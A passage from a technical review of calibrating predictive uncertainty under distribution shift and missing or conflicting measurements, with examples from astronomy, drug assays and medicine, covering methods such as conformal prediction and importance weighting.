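By contrast, the Bayesian network trained on many filters had a smaller typical error on the other sample, where most galaxies are bright and easier to measure, but its share of large misses rose more than fivefold. Soriano and colleagues traced a group of badly wrong predictions to quasars, which were missing from its training data. The network placed many of them at low redshift. A smaller typical error therefore does not show that the uncertainties are reliable.

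Some of the misses on the sample with redshifts from many filters may come from errors in those reference redshifts. Soriano and colleagues also chose the conformal correction for each galaxy by its true redshift, which an astronomer would not know for a new galaxy. To use the method on a survey, astronomers would need another way to assign galaxies to redshift ranges, and the method might then perform worse.

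### Drug assays over time

Sometimes the research itself causes the shift. In drug discovery, chemists use early results to decide which molecules to make next, so a model trained on last year's compounds must predict results for different ones. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*, using 15 AstraZeneca assays (laboratory tests) with between 5,082 and 92,161 compounds each.

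Each assay was divided into five periods, and models were trained on the first one, two or three. The next period was used to choose the model and correct its probabilities, and the one after that to test it. This order matches actual use, where a correction can draw only on past results.

Seven assays measured activity against a particular drug target, and eight measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity. Data from the target assays shifted more, both in chemical structure and in the share of compounds with the desired result. Friesacher and colleagues attribute this to projects working through one family of similar molecules after another, whereas the general assays receive compounds from many projects. They conclude that pronounced shifts impaired popular uncertainty methods, including ensembles, dropout, a Bayesian network and two corrections applied after training.

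The measurements also show why monitoring the inputs is not enough. In two cases, the share of desirable compounds changed greatly while the chemical structures changed little. This can happen because a small change in a molecule can sharply alter its activity, and compounds close to the cut-off can fall on either side of it. Counting the molecular frameworks shared by training and test compounds gave no better warning, since the overlap was about the same for both groups of assays even though their shifts differed.

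### Signs of failure and likely causes

The table lists the patterns from these studies. Recognising them requires labelled cases from the new population, except for very wide intervals and unchanged confidence.

| Sign | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence grows with the severity of the shift | A fixed temperature or multiplier cannot follow the growing error | Temperature scaling under cloud |
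| Confidence barely changes when the inputs are clearly damaged | The embedding hardly responds to the damage | Several Earth-observation encoders |
| Ensemble members agree and are wrong | They share an encoder, training data or a bias | Five classifiers on one frozen encoder |
| Calibration improves under shift but worsens on familiar data | The method lowers confidence on every input | Calibration with texture photographs |
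| Corrected intervals become implausibly wide | The correction multiplies a disagreement that has already grown | Blood pressure from 2.1-second recordings |
| Typical error falls but large misses become more common | The new data contain a group missing from training | Quasars in the redshift sample |
| The share of large misses is stable but the PIT histogram slopes | Wide intervals hide a bias | Bayesian redshift network on faint galaxies |
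| Inputs look familiar but the share of each class changes | Label shift, or small input differences that change the answer | Two drug-target assays |
| Discarding the least confident tenth hardly raises accuracy | Confidence no longer ranks the errors, or accuracy is too low for a visible gain | Satellite images under heavy cloud |

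## When a measurement is missing, degraded or in conflict

Most of the variable stars in Rizhko and Bloom's catalogues had no spectrum, so a model that needs one could not be used on them. A model that accepts incomplete data also has to adjust its uncertainty when a measurement is missing, damaged or in conflict with the others. It should be less confident on average when it has fewer measurements, but not in every case.

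### The rule that confidence should never rise

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, turned the intuition into a rule and tested classifiers against it. Confidence here means the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. If $x_S$ is the data from a set of modalities $S$, and $T$ is a smaller set within $S$, the rule requires

$$\mathrm{conf}(x_T) \le \mathrm{conf}(x_S).$$

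For each test case, the modalities were removed one at a time, in random order, until only one remained. The violation rate is the share of these removals that raised the classifier's confidence.

To lower this rate, they added a penalty to the training loss for each removal:

$$\max\{0,\ \mathrm{conf}(x_T) - \mathrm{conf}(x_S)\}.$$

The penalty is zero unless confidence rises. Without that limit, training would keep rewarding lower confidence even after it had fallen far enough, and would push confidence on incomplete data towards very low values.

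The table gives violation rates for two classifiers designed for incomplete data. CPM-Nets works with whichever modalities are present, while MIWAE fills in the missing ones first.

| Data | CPM-Nets | With penalty | MIWAE | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.6% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| Faces | 39.2% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Animals | 44.4% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% |
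| Birds | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Android malware | 23.4% | 12.6% | 39.2% | 8.4% |

Ma and colleagues also found that the modality responsible differed from case to case, so giving one modality less weight in every case would not solve the problem. The penalty made classifiers more resistant to noise. With heavy noise in the first modality of the bird data, accuracy rose from 71% to 81%. On clean data the gains were 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, often less than the variation between runs.

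The evidence for better calibration is weaker. For CPM-Nets, the log score barely changed on any of the three datasets with published scores, including the animal data, where the violation rate fell by 15 points. A large drop in violations can therefore leave the quality of the probabilities almost unchanged.

### Why a correct model breaks the rule

Suppose a star is equally likely to be a binary or a single star before any measurement. Its light curve is 19 times as likely for a binary, which gives a 95% chance that it is one. Its spectrum, whose errors are independent of the light curve's, is 9 times as likely for a single star. This lowers the odds of a binary from 19:1 to 19:9, or a 68% chance. Removing the spectrum would raise the confidence back to 95%, and both figures are correct for the data they use.

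The penalty would treat this as a fault. Training could avoid the penalty only by lowering the 95% or raising the 68%, and either change would make a correct probability wrong.

Ma and colleagues justify the rule with mutual information, which measures how much a measurement reduces uncertainty on average, not in every case. Suppose the spectrum can give only two results, one 9 times as likely for a binary as for a single star, and the other the reverse. Among stars with a 95% chance of being binaries based on the light curve, 86% get the supporting result and rise to 99.4%, while 14% get the contrary result and fall to 68%. Average confidence stays at 95%, and average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.29 to 0.17 bits. The spectrum is useful, but even a perfect model breaks the rule for the 14% of stars that get the contrary result.

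The correct violation rate can be much higher. For example, a spectral feature might appear in one binary out of six and never in a single star. If the light curve gives a 60% chance of a binary, a tenth of such stars show the feature and are then certain to be binaries. For the other nine-tenths, the probability of a binary falls to 56%, so a perfect model has a violation rate of 90%. Nobody can tell whether a measured rate of 20% is too high without knowing the rate for a perfect model.

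Two weaker versions of the rule are still useful. First, an ideal model's average confidence over a large set of cases cannot rise when a modality is removed, because its average confidence equals its accuracy and extra data cannot lower the best achievable accuracy. A rise therefore points to poor calibration or poor use of the extra modality. Second, if a spectrum contains only noise and the model can detect this, the prediction should be the same as with no spectrum, so higher confidence means the model has treated noise as evidence.

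### Calibrating each pattern of available data

A more direct check is to measure calibration separately for each combination of available modalities. Suppose 80% of stars have a spectrum, and that age errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 billion years for stars with a spectrum and 2 billion for those without. A single interval of plus or minus 2 billion years covers 90% of all stars, but 95% of those with a spectrum and only 68% of those without. Intervals of plus or minus 1.6 and 3.3 billion years would cover 90% of each group.

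Conformal prediction can set these widths using a separate calibration set for each pattern. Coverage then holds within every pattern if the calibration stars and new stars with that pattern are exchangeable. It also holds when the patterns become more or less common, which a single width does not guarantee.

*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) tests what happens when a threshold set on complete data is applied to incomplete data. Its four datasets contain Swiss apartment rents, prices of goods sold online, popularity scores for pet photographs and ages of people in portraits. None contains scientific measurements, so the effect sizes may not carry over to spectra or light curves.

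Azizi trained a predictor on tabular data plus text, images or both, then tested it with the embeddings of one or more modalities replaced by zeros. Azizi calculated two widths for the prediction intervals, each with a coverage target of 95%. The original width came from complete calibration cases, and the matched width came from calibration cases with the same modalities removed as in the test.

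| Data | What remains | Coverage, original width | Coverage, matched width | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | Table and images | 90.7% | 94.2% | +21% |
| Rents | Table and text | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Rents | Table only | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |
| Prices | Table only | 93.0% | 95.0% | +13% |
| Pet photographs | Table only | 93.8% | 95.1% | +14% |
| Portraits | Table and images | 95.0% | 95.0% | +1% |
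| Portraits | Table and text | 75.9% | 95.3% | +123% |
| Portraits | Table only | 75.8% | 95.3% | +125% |

In the worst case, coverage fell to 76%, and restoring it required intervals 2.25 times as wide. Losing the text from the portrait data had little effect. A single width, set by pooling all the patterns of missing data, covered 99.8% of the cases missing text, with intervals twice as wide as necessary, but only 93% of the cases missing images.

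Some of the extra interval width may be avoidable. The predictor was trained only on complete data, and no input marked a block of zeros as a missing image. A predictor trained on incomplete cases might make smaller errors, so its intervals could be narrower.

The test also removed modalities from cases that originally had them, which for stars would mean hiding existing spectra. Stars with spectra are mostly bright, so an interval width calibrated on them could be too small for faint stars without spectra. Azizi notes that the experiments do not cover data that are missing naturally or whose absence carries information. For such cases, the calibration set needs labelled stars that really lack spectra, and those labels are often the hardest to get.

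### Evidence from each modality

In Azizi's experiments, the calibration step does all the work of adjusting to a missing modality. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, builds part of the adjustment into the classifier. A separate output for each modality gives an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. Two modalities with evidence $e_k^{(1)}$ and $e_k^{(2)}$ combine by a form of Dempster's rule:

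$$e_k = e_k^{(1)} + e_k^{(2)} + \frac{e_k^{(1)}e_k^{(2)}}{K}.$$

The total evidence gives a probability for each class and a "vacuity", which is high when there is little evidence of any kind:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j e_j + K}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j e_j + K}.$$

A missing modality contributes zero evidence and leaves the result unchanged, so nothing has to be filled in. As an example, suppose a light curve gives 8 units of evidence that a star is a binary and none that it is single:

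| Spectrum | Combined evidence (binary, single) | Chance of a binary | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 8, 0 | 90% | 0.20 |
| Gives 8 units for a binary | 48, 0 | 98% | 0.04 |
| Gives 8 units for a single star | 8, 8 | 50% | 0.11 |

Vacuity is lower when the spectrum contradicts the light curve than when the spectrum is missing, because it measures how much evidence there is. The conflict shows up only in the class probabilities, so someone who monitored vacuity alone would rate the contradictory case as safer than the incomplete one.

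The rule also mistakenly counts an error shared by two modalities as two pieces of evidence, as the fusion formula for independent measurements does. Moayedikia's classifier uses the same rule to add evidence computed from all the modalities together, even though that evidence comes from the same data. Its probabilities are therefore not guaranteed to be calibrated. The guarantee comes from a final conformal step, which sets a separate threshold for each pattern of modalities and outputs a set of classes.

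### Coverage by pattern

Moayedikia measured coverage against a 90% target for every pattern of available inputs in three public datasets, none of them scientific. For digits recorded as an image and a spoken word, coverage was 88.9% to 89.3% across the three patterns. For sentiment in videos, with text, audio and pictures, it ranged from 88.1% with audio alone to 90.7% with pictures alone. For humour in recorded talks, it ranged from 87.7% to 92.2%, and each pattern had only about 150 test cases.

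The comparison method used one threshold for all patterns. On the digits, it covered 89.3% of complete cases but only 66.7% of incomplete ones. On the sentiment data, it erred in the other direction, covering 87.9% of complete cases and 94.3% of incomplete ones.

Moayedikia attributes these gaps to using a single threshold for a mixture of patterns, but that is probably not the whole explanation. By the usual conformal guarantee, a threshold set on the same mixture as the test data should cover about 90% of cases overall, but this one covered 74% on the digits and 93% on the sentiment data. On all three datasets, its coverage was close to 90% only for complete cases, which suggests that it was set on complete cases. If so, the comparison mostly shows the danger of applying a threshold set on complete data to incomplete data, and a threshold set on the mixture would have come closer to 90%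 overall.

Good coverage also came with large sets. The digit classifier listed an average of 5.65 of the ten digits. In the humour data, which has two classes, the average set had 1.72 classes. At least 72% of the sets therefore listed both "funny" and "not funny", which always includes the truth but gives the user no information.

Moayedikia suggests that vacuity can show which missing modality to collect. On the humour data, vacuity roughly doubled or tripled when the text was missing, and accuracy fell by a few points. But on the sentiment data, adding audio and pictures to the text lowered average vacuity from 0.24 to 0.17 while accuracy stayed at 45.3%, so collecting a modality that lowers vacuity may not improve predictions.

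### How many labels the patterns need

With $M$ modalities there are $2^M - 1$ patterns that contain at least one. Moayedikia recommends about 100 labelled cases for each:

| Modalities | Patterns | Labelled cases at 100 per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 300 |
| 3 | 7 | 700 |
| 5 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 102,300 |

These totals assume that the labels are spread evenly, and rare patterns need a much larger random sample. But many patterns never occur. Surveys produce only a small number of the roughly 550 billion patterns that AION-1's 39 kinds of data allow.

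A threshold set from 100 calibration cases is still imprecise. In a simulated test with four modalities and 100 calibration cases per pattern, coverage ranged from 85.6% to 94.7% across the 15 patterns of available modalities. Chance alone would produce about this range with so few calibration cases and only about 33 test cases per pattern in each run.

One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to hide modalities from complete cases, so that each labelled case can be used for every pattern of missing modalities. This works only if the absence of a modality carries no information. Moayedikia instead groups similar patterns and calibrates them together, which guarantees coverage for the group but not for each pattern in it. For stars, it would make sense to group patterns with similar errors. Two patterns that differ only in an uninformative infrared band could share a threshold, but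 patterns with and without a spectrum probably should not.

### Disagreement as a warning

When all the measurements are present but conflict, the conflict changes neither the pattern of available data nor the uncertainty that the fusion formula reports. Suppose a light curve puts a star's age at 3 billion years and a spectrum puts it at 6 billion, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 billion. The gap between the estimates is more than four times the standard deviation of their difference, so at least one is probably wrong or has an understated error. With a flat prior, the formula still gives 4.5 billion years, with a 90% interval from 3.9 to 5.1 that excludes both estimates and is as wide as it would be if they had agreed.

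Azizi uses disagreement to adjust the width. A separate predictor for each of $K$ modalities estimates the answer, and the disagreement score is the standard deviation of the estimates $\hat y_k$ around their mean $\bar y$:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat y_k - \bar y\big)^2}.$$

For ages of 3 and 6 billion years, $d$ is 1.5 billion years.

One procedure scales the intervals continuously. It follows the locally weighted conformal method but takes its scale from the disagreement score:

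$$a(x) = \sqrt{1 + \gamma\, d(x)^2}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and $d$ is in billions of years, a score of 1.5 makes the margin added on each side 1.8 times as large as it would be with perfect agreement. Developers choose $\gamma$ using separate tuning data. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all cases.

The other procedure divides cases into groups with low, medium and high disagreement and sets a threshold for each. As with patterns of available data, this guarantees coverage within each group. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled cases per group.

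Azizi compared the scaled intervals with ordinary conformal ones in 60 runs on the four datasets. The scaled intervals were narrower in 39 runs, the same in 13 and wider in 8. Average widths fell only slightly, by 3.5% for rents, 1.7% for pet photographs and 0.4% for portraits, and did not fall for prices. For the one-third of cases with the most disagreement, coverage was 92.3% with ordinary intervals, 93.7% with scaling and 94.8% with separate thresholds. Disagreement did identify harder cases, but ordinary intervals' coverage of them was already within three points of the target.

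Tuning the scale $\gamma$ also requires labels, and in Azizi's simulations it began to help only with 200 to 400 held-out cases. Fixing $\gamma$ at 1 avoids the tuning, but it made intervals about a fifth wider when disagreement was uninformative.

### When agreement is misleading

Two measurements that share an error can agree while both are wrong, a limitation Azizi acknowledges. Widening intervals when measurements disagree does not help in these cases, and the scaled procedure may make their intervals narrower than before.

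Estimates can also agree because neither measurement contains much information about the star's age. A predictor trained to minimize squared error returns a value close to the population's average age when its input is mostly noise. If both the light curve and the spectrum are very noisy, both predictors return about the same average, so $d$ is close to zero even though the star could have almost any age.

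The reverse can happen when one measurement is much better than the other. Suppose the average age is 5 billion years, a precise spectrum correctly gives 9 billion, and a poor light curve gives 5 billion. The score is 2 billion years, although the spectrum's estimate needs no correction. Here disagreement mostly indicates that the star is older than average. Azizi suggests weighting the sources by reliability in future work. One could also compare each difference with the difference expected from the stated errors, as in the example of the star with ages of 3 and 6 billion years.

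When only one modality is left, the formula gives $d = 0$, the same score as perfect agreement. A system that uses disagreement as an alarm therefore needs a separate rule for missing data. For this reason, Azizi kept the set of modalities fixed in all the experiments with continuous scaling.

### Patient records and chest X-rays

The medical system MedCertAIn uses a different measure of disagreement. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, trained it to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. For each patient, it uses a chest X-ray and the first 48 hours of clinical measurements, such as vital signs.

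The researchers trained the system with a penalty for confident predictions on a set of cases where it should be uncertain. Most of these cases are damaged copies of the 4,485 training cases. The researchers cut off the start of the clinical record, added noise to it or reversed its time order, and cropped, blurred or inverted the X-ray. They also included 862 undamaged cases in which the embeddings of the record and the X-ray were unusually dissimilar, which they took as a sign of conflict.

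To test the uncertainties, they discarded the most uncertain patients in steps, from none to 99%, and measured the model's AUROC on the rest. AUROC is the chance that a patient who died has a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

| Cases used to teach uncertainty | AUROC, all patients | Average AUROC after discarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Dissimilar pairs | 0.821 | 0.749 |
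| Damaged copies | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Both | 0.835 | 0.857 |

The damaged copies alone account for about nine-tenths of the improvement in the last column. Lechuga López and colleagues call the gains from similarity modest. One likely reason is that an X-ray and a record of vital signs measure different things. A dissimilar pair may contain complementary information, which should make a prediction more certain, but the method trains the model to be less certain about such pairs.

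The last column is also hard to interpret as a test of uncertainty. Without the special cases, discarding uncertain patients lowered AUROC from 0.820 to 0.711, which can happen even when the uncertainties are sensible. Most patients survive, so the model's predictions are most certain for those at low risk. The patients left after discarding are harder to rank because their risks are so similar.

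None of these figures measures calibration, and Lechuga López and colleagues report that it did not consistently improve. They also used only patients with both kinds of data, so their results don't show how the system would behave for a patient with no X-ray.

### Inputs that are present but damaged

A damaged measurement can be harder to handle than a missing one because it still looks like evidence. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modality Fault Lines* with 14 general-purpose AI models that accept text, sound, and images or video. The models answered 273 multiple-choice questions, first with clean inputs and then with inputs damaged at four grades, from 10 to 70.

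At the highest grade, deleting words lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, shuffling them lowered it by 8 to 15, and visual noise lowered it by 3 to 16. Lower image resolution and distorted sound had little effect. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on clean inputs, fell from 84% to 73% when words were deleted.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because damage removes information. To separate out that part, Kang and colleagues also asked people to answer the damaged questions. On questions that were still answerable, the models' accuracy fell by 5.5 to 10.9 points more than people's, depending on the type of damage, so the models were failing to use information that was still there.

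When the images had heavy noise, all 14 models were less accurate with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The difference was 1 to 3 points in the four models tested most thoroughly. Models may rely too much on text that looks nearly intact, though Kang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish the cause. The evidence is weaker than 14 matching results would suggest, because the differences are small for 273 questions and several of the models are closely related.

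These are accuracy results, and a model whose confidence fell by the same amount would still be calibrated. But a threshold based only on which modalities are present could not adjust for the damage, because all these inputs count as complete. A spectrum ruined by cloud would get the same threshold as a clean one. Developers can define the patterns by quality as well as presence, for example by signal-to-noise ratio, but this takes more labels. If each of three modalities can be absent, poor or good, there are 26 patterns to calibrate instead of 7.

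## Correcting for a shift that can be measured

A correction fitted to familiar data fails under a shift because it contains no information about the new population (the target). Researchers often have some of that information. Astronomers, for example, know the brightness and colours of every galaxy in a new survey, even if they have spectra for very few. The right correction depends on what researchers know about the target and what they can assume has stayed the same.

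| What is known about the target | Correction | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements without answers | Importance weights | The same measurements imply the same distribution of answers |
| The new frequency of each class | Label-shift correction | Each class produces the same measurements as before |
| A few hundred answers | New calibration on those cases | The labelled cases are a random sample of the target |
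| Answers that arrive after each prediction | Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing, but only long-run coverage is guaranteed |

### Importance weights

Under covariate shift, the inputs have a density $p_s(x)$ in the labelled data and $p_t(x)$ in the target, while $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both. The importance weight of an input is the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

Let $L(x,y)$ be anything that can be computed from a labelled case, such as a loss, or a 1 if the interval contains the truth and a 0 if it doesn't. Its average in the target is

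$$\mathbb{E}_t[L] = \iint L(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx\,dy = \iint L(x,y)\,w(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_s(x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_s[w\,L].$$

A weighted average over labelled cases therefore estimates performance in the target without any target labels.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled galaxies are bright and 100 are faint, but 90% of the target galaxies are faint. The model's 90% intervals contain the true redshift for 95% of bright galaxies and 45% of faint ones. Coverage on the labelled set is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$, as intended. Among the target galaxies it is $0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 45\% = 50\%$. The weights are $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for a bright galaxy and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for a faint one, and the weighted coverage of the labelled set is the correct 50%.

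The weighted estimate is less precise, because it depends mostly on the 100 faint galaxies. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900/81 + 100 \times 81} \approx 123.$$

At a coverage of 90%, the standard error is 0.9 points with 1,000 cases but 2.7 points with 123.

### Weighted conformal prediction

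The same weights can correct conformal intervals, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) show in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction relies on the new case being equally likely to have any rank among the errors. Imagine seeing the $n$ calibration cases and the new case together without knowing which is new. If case $i$ is the new one, its input came from $p_t$ and all the others came from $p_s$, so the joint density is

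$$p_t(x_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p_s(x_j)\prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j) = w(x_i)\prod_j p_s(x_j)\,p(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Everything after $w(x_i)$ is the same for every $i$. The probability that case $i$ is the new one is therefore

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

Weighted conformal prediction sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and adds up their $p_i$ until the total reaches 90%. The error at that point is the interval's half-width. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the weights are correct, average coverage in the target is at least 90%.

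For a new faint galaxy in the example, the weights add up to 1,009, so the errors at or below the threshold must have a total weight of 908. The 900 bright galaxies contribute only 100 in total. If all their errors fall below the threshold, the other 808 must come from 90 of the 100 faint galaxies, so the threshold is the 90th smallest faint error. If errors are Gaussian within each group, the new intervals are about 2.7 times as wide as the old ones. They cover about 89% of faint galaxies and nearly all bright ones.

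Weighting thus restores average coverage but gives bright galaxies wider intervals than they need. With 100 labelled faint galaxies, separate thresholds for the two groups would work better, because each group would get 90% coverage whatever the mix of bright and faint galaxies. Weighting is more useful when the shift is gradual or involves several measurements, so that there are no obvious groups.

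The method can also return an infinite interval. At the 90% level, this happens when the new case has more than a tenth of the total weight, which in the example would require a weight above 111.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to create a known shift and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Nominal 90% intervals had these average coverages:

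| Test data and method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than without it. Ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data showed the same variation when it used only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample explains the difference. The test conditions were favourable, because the problem had only five input features and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift.

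As with ordinary conformal prediction, coverage with a single calibration set can fall below the guaranteed average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies this variation and warns against judging it by the largest weight alone. In its example, the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But these weights imply that the region holds about 0.05% of the labelled population, and the effective sample size falls by only about 17%.

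### Estimating the weights

The weights don't require separate estimates of $p_t$ and $p_s$. Developers can train a classifier to tell target inputs from labelled ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input a probability $\hat c(x)$ of coming from the target, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat c(x)}{1-\hat c(x)}.$$

A galaxy with a 90% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 9. These probabilities must be calibrated, especially near 100%, where a change from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999. Tibshirani and colleagues' random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 100%, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99%. This keeps the weights finite but makes the largest ones too small.

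Another method weights each labelled galaxy by counting its neighbours. It finds the distance to the $M$th nearest labelled galaxy and counts the target galaxies within that distance. If the labelled and target samples are the same size and 24 target galaxies are within the distance of the eighth labelled neighbour, the weight is 24/8 = 3. In *Photo-z Estimation*, Izbicki, Lee and Freeman (2016) compared six ways of estimating these weights, and this one consistently did as well as or better than the others.

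Sometimes the weights can be calculated from the selection procedure. *A Unified Photometric Redshift Calibration for Weak Lensing Surveys* (2025) estimates the probability that a spectroscopic survey targeted each galaxy, then gives more weight to galaxies that were less likely to be targeted.

### Redshifts from unrepresentative spectra

Redshift estimation is a natural test for these methods, since spectra exist mostly for bright galaxies while imaging surveys consist mostly of faint ones. Izbicki and colleagues worked with 435,875 galaxies with spectra and 538,974 without. They assumed that, among galaxies with the same brightness and colours, the chance of having a spectrum does not depend on redshift. This makes the problem a covariate shift. To choose between models, they used a weighted version of the CDE loss:

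$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{k=1}^{n_t}\int \hat f(z \mid x_k^t)^2\,dz \;-\; \frac{2}{n_s}\sum_{k=1}^{n_s}\hat w(x_k^s)\,\hat f(z_k^s \mid x_k^s).$$

The first term needs no redshifts, so it uses the $n_t$ target galaxies directly. The second term uses the $n_s$ galaxies with spectra and weights them to represent the target.

About 80% of the labelled galaxies had a weight of zero because no target galaxies resembled them. Izbicki and colleagues replaced these with labelled galaxies that did resemble the target, which greatly improved the density estimates. Collecting more spectra of galaxies like the ones they replaced would have added little.

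Weights helped only some models. A method that smooths the redshifts of a galaxy's nearest labelled neighbours did well without them, even under a strong simulated shift. It used only eight neighbours in that test, and the relation between colour and redshift hardly varies within such a small neighbourhood. A method that fits one smooth function to all the data was sensitive to the shift and needed the weights. Improving such a fit in one region makes it less accurate in another, and the weights set how much each region counts.

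Freeman, Izbicki and Lee (2017) show this trade-off in *A unified framework for constructing, tuning and assessing photometric redshift density estimates*. Without a correction, their estimates were good only in a region that held less than 8% of the target galaxies. Weighting made the estimates worse in that region but good in most of the rest.

### StratLearn-z

*StratLearn-z* (Moretti, Autenrieth and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of being labelled to divide galaxies into groups instead of weighting them. It estimates this probability, the propensity score, by logistic regression on brightness and colours. It then sorts the labelled and target galaxies together into five equal groups by score and trains separate models in each. Within a group, the labelled and target galaxies have similar distributions of brightness and colour, so the shift is much smaller.

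They tested this on simulated galaxies, with 20,000 labelled and about 63,000 target galaxies in each of 15 runs. The comparison program, GPz, predicts a single Gaussian for each galaxy and was trained without groups. Lower values are better for all three measures:

| Measure | StratLearn-z, no shift | StratLearn-z, strong shift | GPz, no shift | GPz, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.153 |
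| Average bias | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| Median CRPS | 0.0079 | 0.0112 | 0.0069 | 0.0092 |

StratLearn-z had about half the error of GPz under the strong shift. The grouping cannot account for the whole difference, because StratLearn-z also had a lower error with no shift. Its error grew by 40% under the shift, compared with 81% for GPz. Training the same models with and without groups would have been a cleaner test.

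StratLearn-z did less well on uncertainty. Its PIT histograms peaked in the middle, a sign that its predictive distributions were too wide, and its median CRPS was worse than GPz's with and without the shift. Its CRPS was much better than GPz's at high redshift, however, where labelled galaxies were scarce. When Moretti and colleagues ran GPz within the five groups, its PIT histograms barely changed. The excess width therefore probably comes from the models inside StratLearn-z, not from the grouping, but grouping also did not noticeably improve GPz's marginal calibration.

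Grouping does not remove the shortage of labels. Under the strong shift, the group least likely to have spectra had only about 500 labelled galaxies for about 16,000 target galaxies. The simulated selection depended only on a galaxy's brightness, which the models received as an input, so the covariate-shift assumption was true by construction.

### Later results

Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, used weights to estimate how eleven methods would perform on quasars without spectra. Their test set had 13,538 quasars, but the weights reduced the effective sample size to about 1.6% of that, or 217. To reduce the loss, they also raised each weight to the power 0.36, which kept the effective size at 30%. Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals was as follows for two of the methods:

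| Method | No weights | Reduced weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | 88.3% | 84.2% | 79.4% ± 2.9 |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% ± 1.5 |

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many artificial tables. It takes the labelled quasars as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. The weighted test suggests a gap of more than ten points between the methods, whereas an ordinary test would have shown about two.

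Reducing the weights makes the coverage estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes a population that differs from the target. In the bright-and-faint example, taking the square root of the weights raises the effective sample size from 123 to 360. But the weighted sample is then half bright and half faint, and its coverage is 70%, compared with 50% in the target.

In *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift Estimators*, Dey and Speagle (2026) tested a harder kind of selection. They kept labels for only 8.7% of their simulated galaxies, mostly bright ones. Within each range of brightness and colour, they also removed every galaxy above a certain redshift from the labelled set. This breaks the covariate-shift assumption, because whether a galaxy has a label depends directly on its redshift.

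Importance weights and StratLearn each changed the CDE loss by less than 10%. Dey and Speagle instead recommend adding about 1,000 labelled galaxies chosen to represent the target. This improved the loss of the foundation model LimiX-2 from −11.74 to −13.35 (14%) when there were 1,000 biased galaxies to start from, but only from −15.26 to −15.34 (0.5%) when there were 35,011. These figures don't show that the extra labels worked better than importance weights or StratLearn in the larger sample, because a change of less than 10% could still be larger than 0.5%.

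The choice of model mattered more there. CMNN, the best of the specialised programs, reached only −12.23 with all 35,011 biased galaxies and 10,000 representative ones. These scores measure the predicted densities as a whole, and the paper does not report interval coverage, so a model with a good score could still have intervals that are too narrow for faint galaxies.

### When the class frequencies change

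Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{p_s(y \mid x)\,p_t(y)/p_s(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_s(y' \mid x)\,p_t(y')/p_s(y')}.$$

This calculation lowered a fast-spinning star's chance of being young from 80% to 31% in a field with fewer young stars. It works only if the original probabilities are calibrated.

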